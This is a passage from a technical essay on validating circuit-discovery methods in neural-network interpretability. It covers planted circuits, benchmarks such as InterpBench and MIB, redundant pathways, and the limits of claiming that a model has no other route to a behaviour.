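A perfect fit is weak evidence that a formula is correct. In the four-component example, six formulas fit the usual six runs perfectly, and all six make wrong predictions about other ablations. An analyst can test the method on networks whose structure is known, and can test the formula by predicting the results of new ablations. How much testing is needed depends on what the formula will be used for, because a formula that predicts most ablations well may still be useless for ruling out a hidden route to a harmful behaviour.

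### Planting a known structure

CNA's developers test the method by *inverse search*, which Baumgartner and Ambühl describe. The tester chooses a structure, such as A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y, and simulates data from it, perhaps with some rows missing or wrong. They then run CNA on the data and compare the output with the chosen structure.

Baumgartner and Ambühl score the output in three ways. The output is *correct* if at least one of the returned formulas is a submodel of the true one. It is *error-free* if it is correct or empty, since an empty output contains no false claims. Its *completeness* is the share of the true structure that it recovers.

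These scores are too lenient for circuits because a submodel can make wrong predictions about new ablations. A tester should also count wrong predictions and report how many of the returned formulas are submodels.

The published simulations of QCA and CNA also start from a ready-made table, so they test only the step from table to formula. An inverse search on a real network would also test the choice of factors, baseline, prompts and cut-off. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong formula even if the method itself is sound.

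### Networks with known circuits

Tracr compiles short programs into transformers whose circuits are known exactly. But most of the weights and activations in a compiled transformer are zero, and each feature has its own subspace, whereas trained networks often pack many features into the same neurons. A method could therefore do well on Tracr's transformers and still fail on a trained one.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 implementing Tracr programs and one implementing a simplified IOI circuit. During training, they copied a component's activation from one input into a run on another, made the matching change in the program, and penalised the network if the two answers differed. They also penalised any change in the answer when they overwrote a component with no counterpart in the program. The resulting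 weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network than Tracr's compiled weights do.

The correct answer depends on the ablation baseline. Under mean ablation, only components of the planted circuit affected the output, but under zero ablation other components did too. A tester who used zero ablation and scored a method against the planted circuit could mark it wrong for reporting real effects.

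On the 16 main models, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC recovered the circuits best. EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching (EAP) that averages gradients over several points between two inputs, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a known IOI circuit. They scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. One version of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and plain EAP 0.73, compared with 0.44 for random rankings. Measuring the exact effect of each edge individually scored only 0.28. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this slow method may have suffered from using fewer examples, and that single-edge effects may not predict the effect of removing several edges at once.

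Neither resource can show whether a method finds alternative pathways, since each InterpBench model implements just one circuit. Suppose a program has two pathways, A\*B and C\*D, that detect the same signal, and it answers "yes" if either does. Overwriting any one of the four components alone never changes the program's answer, so a network in which that component does nothing would pass that test. To plant both pathways, the training would have to overwrite sets of components, such as A together with C, which Gupta and colleagues' definition of the intervention allows.

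A tester would also need networks without separate pathways, to check for false alarms. One could have a single pathway and several irrelevant components, and another could add up its components' outputs. If a method reports two mechanisms in either network, its report of two mechanisms in GPT-2 is weak evidence that GPT-2 has two.

### Small networks and complete tables

When a network is small enough, the tester can ablate every combination of its hidden neurons and use the results to check CNA. Méloux and colleagues studied XOR networks with two hidden layers of three neurons each, so 64 ablations give a complete table with the six neurons as factors. The tester can read every minimal sufficient set from this table, then give CNA only a third of the rows and see which sets it recovers. Yavuz's saved tables would allow the same test on 12 neurons in a language model.

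The language models in OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), which were trained with nearly all their weights fixed at zero, are also good candidates for the method. One model closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its circuit for this task has nine parts: five channels of the residual stream, two MLP neurons, and two channels of an attention head. OpenAI reports that the circuit works with the rest of the model removed, and that the model fails at the task when the circuit's edges are deleted.

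These two results leave open whether there is a second pathway. If the behaviour is monotone, the second result means that every pathway uses at least one of the deleted edges, but another pathway could share some of them and avoid the rest. Deleting each edge separately would settle the question. If the behaviour stops every time, every pathway contains all of these edges, and the circuit is the only pathway.

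### Predicting ablations that were not used

The correct formula for a large language model isn't known in advance, but an analyst can always test a recovered formula by fitting it to some of the ablations and predicting the results of the rest. Joint ablations make the best test, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that measuring every head individually, including its interaction with the rest of the model, doesn't determine what several heads do together.

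The formula also has to predict better than simpler methods. One simpler method is to add up the components' separate effects, but for GPT-2 small's main name movers and their backups, this gives only about half of the damage from ablating them together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the effects of a random set of the same size were roughly additive, so the extra damage is specific to these heads, and a formula that includes the backups should predict it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, proposes a similar comparison for circuits made of learned features, to test whether a circuit's connections improve predictions over descriptions of the separate features alone.

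Average accuracy can hide a complete failure to detect redundancy, because few runs may ablate enough components to reveal it. For example, in *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026), the interaction between main heads and their backups was clear when both groups were ablated completely, but it added little to predictions over many partial ablations, which rarely came close to removing both groups. The analyst should therefore report accuracy separately for the runs where the formula predicts that the behaviour stops, and include runs for which rival formulas make different predictions.

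A pathway should also be physically able to carry the signal. *FlyHack* (2026) tested a model of a fly's visual system with 604 connections. It first replaced the signals of all connections outside a candidate set with their averages for the same stimulus. A greedy search then usually found a small "sufficient" set, with a median of 4.5 connections, but only 3 of these 16 sets contained any path from a light receptor to the output. The averages had leaked information about the stimulus. When the signals were set to zero instead, the search found no set of up to 60 connections that worked in any of the ten versions of the model. Running CNA on the ablations that used averages could therefore produce a short formula that fits well but describes only the leak.

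### Tests that expect one circuit

In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues turned the usual idea of a good circuit into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The *equivalence* test checks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. The *independence* test checks whether the model's performance without the circuit is unrelated to its original performance. The *minimality* test checks for unnecessary edges by comparing each edge's effect with that of edges added at random.

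| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| copying a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| completing Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges in the IOI circuit and half of those in the later-year circuit with little effect on how well either circuit matched the model. Even so, both circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model.

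Redundancy makes these tests hard to interpret. In the four-component example, the circuit of A and B is minimal and does the task, but it fails the independence test because C and D can still do the task without it. The circuit of all four components passes independence but fails minimality, because the task still gets done if any one of them is removed. No circuit in this network can pass all three tests, even though we know exactly how the network works.

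A shared bottleneck causes the opposite problem. In S\*A + S\*B ↔ Y, the circuit of S and A does the task and needs both parts, and removing it leaves nothing that can do the task. The circuit therefore passes every test, but the analyst doesn't learn about B.

More recent checks search directly for smaller circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges. For IOI, cutting those edges lowered accuracy to 0.52, compared with 0.98 after cutting the same number of random edges. But only 15 per cent of the edges mattered individually, and five of the seven circuits small enough to search exhaustively contained a smaller circuit that also worked.

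MIB's scoring also rewards small circuits, though it doesn't require one fixed size. It measures faithfulness, which is 0 if a circuit does no better than a fully ablated model and 1 if its output favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model's does. CPR is the average faithfulness over many circuit sizes, and higher is better. CMD is the average distance between faithfulness and 1 over those sizes, and lower is better.

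In the MIB competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), several methods reached a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. A combination of four methods achieved the best CPR, 2.43. By this measure, the circuits it found favored the correct name more than twice as strongly as the full model did, which is further evidence that IOI isn't monotone.

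Entrants submit either one circuit for each of nine sizes or a single ranking of all the components, so they cannot report alternative circuits of the same size. Suppose a method correctly reports A\*B + C\*D, with all four components equally important. If the ties are broken so that A and C rank first, the circuit does not work until it contains three of the four components, and the method's CPR, measured at each added component, is 0.38. A method that found only A\*B would rank A and B first and score 0.63.

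Chen and colleagues object that both kinds of benchmark assume a single correct mechanism. This objection applies more strongly to answer keys than to MIB's tests on ordinary language models. If a key lists only A and B, then C and D count as errors. Under MIB's faithfulness scores, A\*B and C\*D would do equally well, but finding both would earn no extra credit. A fairer benchmark would accept several sets of components per task and score each set by how well it predicts the results of new joint ablations.

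### Predicting, editing and comparing

Someone who wants to shrink a model needs to know which components can be removed without hurting performance. A formula is good enough for this if it correctly predicts the results of the ablations under consideration. It doesn't have to be the only formula that fits, since formulas that make the same predictions for those ablations identify the same components as removable.

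Removing a capability requires disabling a blocking set while leaving other abilities intact, so the table needs an outcome column for each ability worth protecting. Suppose that in the four-component example another ability, Z, depends on A. Disabling {A, C} or {A, D} would stop both Y and Z, but disabling {B, C} or {B, D} would stop only Y. Having the whole formula helps here because a search that returned only one blocking set might have returned one that also stops Z.

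Finding a selective blocking set in a language model may be difficult. Li and Subramani warn that model editing and safety interventions often assume that circuits are separate modules, but only their neuron circuits were reasonably specific to a task. Ablating neurons that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits did about 51 points more damage than ablating random neurons. When they ablated only neurons that appeared in at least 85 per cent of the circuits, the difference fell to between 5 and 19 points. Editing only the neurons common to nearly all prompts would therefore leave much of the ability in place.

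The edit also has to work better than edits chosen by methods that take less work. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares circuit-guided interventions with conventional methods and reports that circuit guidance doesn't always do better.

Ambiguity is the main danger in comparing models. Two analysts could run the usual six ablations on identical copies of the four-component network, and one could publish A + C while the other published B + D. Readers would wrongly conclude that the networks differ. A difference is credible only if no formula fits both models under the same baseline, prompts and cut-off. Overlap between circuits is a poor substitute for this check. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work in which moderate overlap between two circuits did not predict how well they matched the model. If the components correspond, as they do before and after fine-tuning, a better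 test is to use one model's formula to predict the results of the other's ablations. Different architectures have no matching heads, so analysts can compare only the form of the formulas, such as a bottleneck with two substitutes.

### Claiming that no other route exists

A safety team might want to claim that a model has no other route to a harmful behaviour. This is the hardest claim to support, because showing that a component matters is much easier than showing that it doesn't. If two runs differ only in A, and Y is present in one and absent in the other, then A matters. To prove that A never matters in a table of 12 factors, Y has to be the same in both runs of all 2,048 such pairs. For one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, there are about 10^43 pairs.

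A component missing from a CNA formula may still matter. Baumgartner and Ambühl would treat an empty result as evidence of irrelevance only if the table includes every factor that could matter and every configuration that could occur. A table of 12 heads chosen from 144 meets neither condition for the model as a whole.

The team may be able to make a weaker but almost equally useful claim, that every route includes at least one component from a particular set. For a monotone behaviour, this is true of any blocking set. One run per prompt shows whether a set blocks the behaviour, so the team doesn't need a list of the routes. This is enough to switch the behaviour off, but not to explain how it works.

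Even this claim can fail if the behaviour isn't monotone, as seems true of IOI, because ablating something else as well could bring the behaviour back. The claim also covers only the prompts that the team tested. If the behaviour stops on all of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts, the team can be 95 per cent confident that it survives on no more than about 0.1 per cent of similar prompts. The behaviour could still appear 1,000 times in a million uses, and someone trying to trigger it would not choose prompts at random. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in which circuits generalised poorly to prompts chosen to break them.

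### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Much of the dispute about redundant circuits is over whether an explanation must be unique. The argument for uniqueness is that an explanation should describe what the model does. If 20 circuits can each perform IOI, choosing one as *the* mechanism is arbitrary, because another researcher could choose a different one with equal support. Shi and colleagues' strict tests reflect this ideal.

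Chen and colleagues, who found those 20 circuits, nevertheless consider each one meaningful, as one of many valid ways for the model to do the task. OpenAI similarly reports that partial explanations of more complicated behaviours still predicted what its sparse models would do. On this view, a circuit has to be useful, but it is unreasonable to require it to be unique, because training never pushed the network towards a single mechanism.

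Usefulness is a reasonable standard for predictions if they are about new ablations and beat a simple baseline. It is too weak for claims about what the intact model relies on, because a circuit can do the task in isolation by a method the model doesn't normally use. It is also too weak for claims that nothing else can do the task.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a network can have several pathways and still have only one correct description. For a monotone behaviour, the complete list of pathways is unique, so finding many circuits is a reason to list them all. But the list may be too long to be useful, as with the 924 terms of the 12-component sum.
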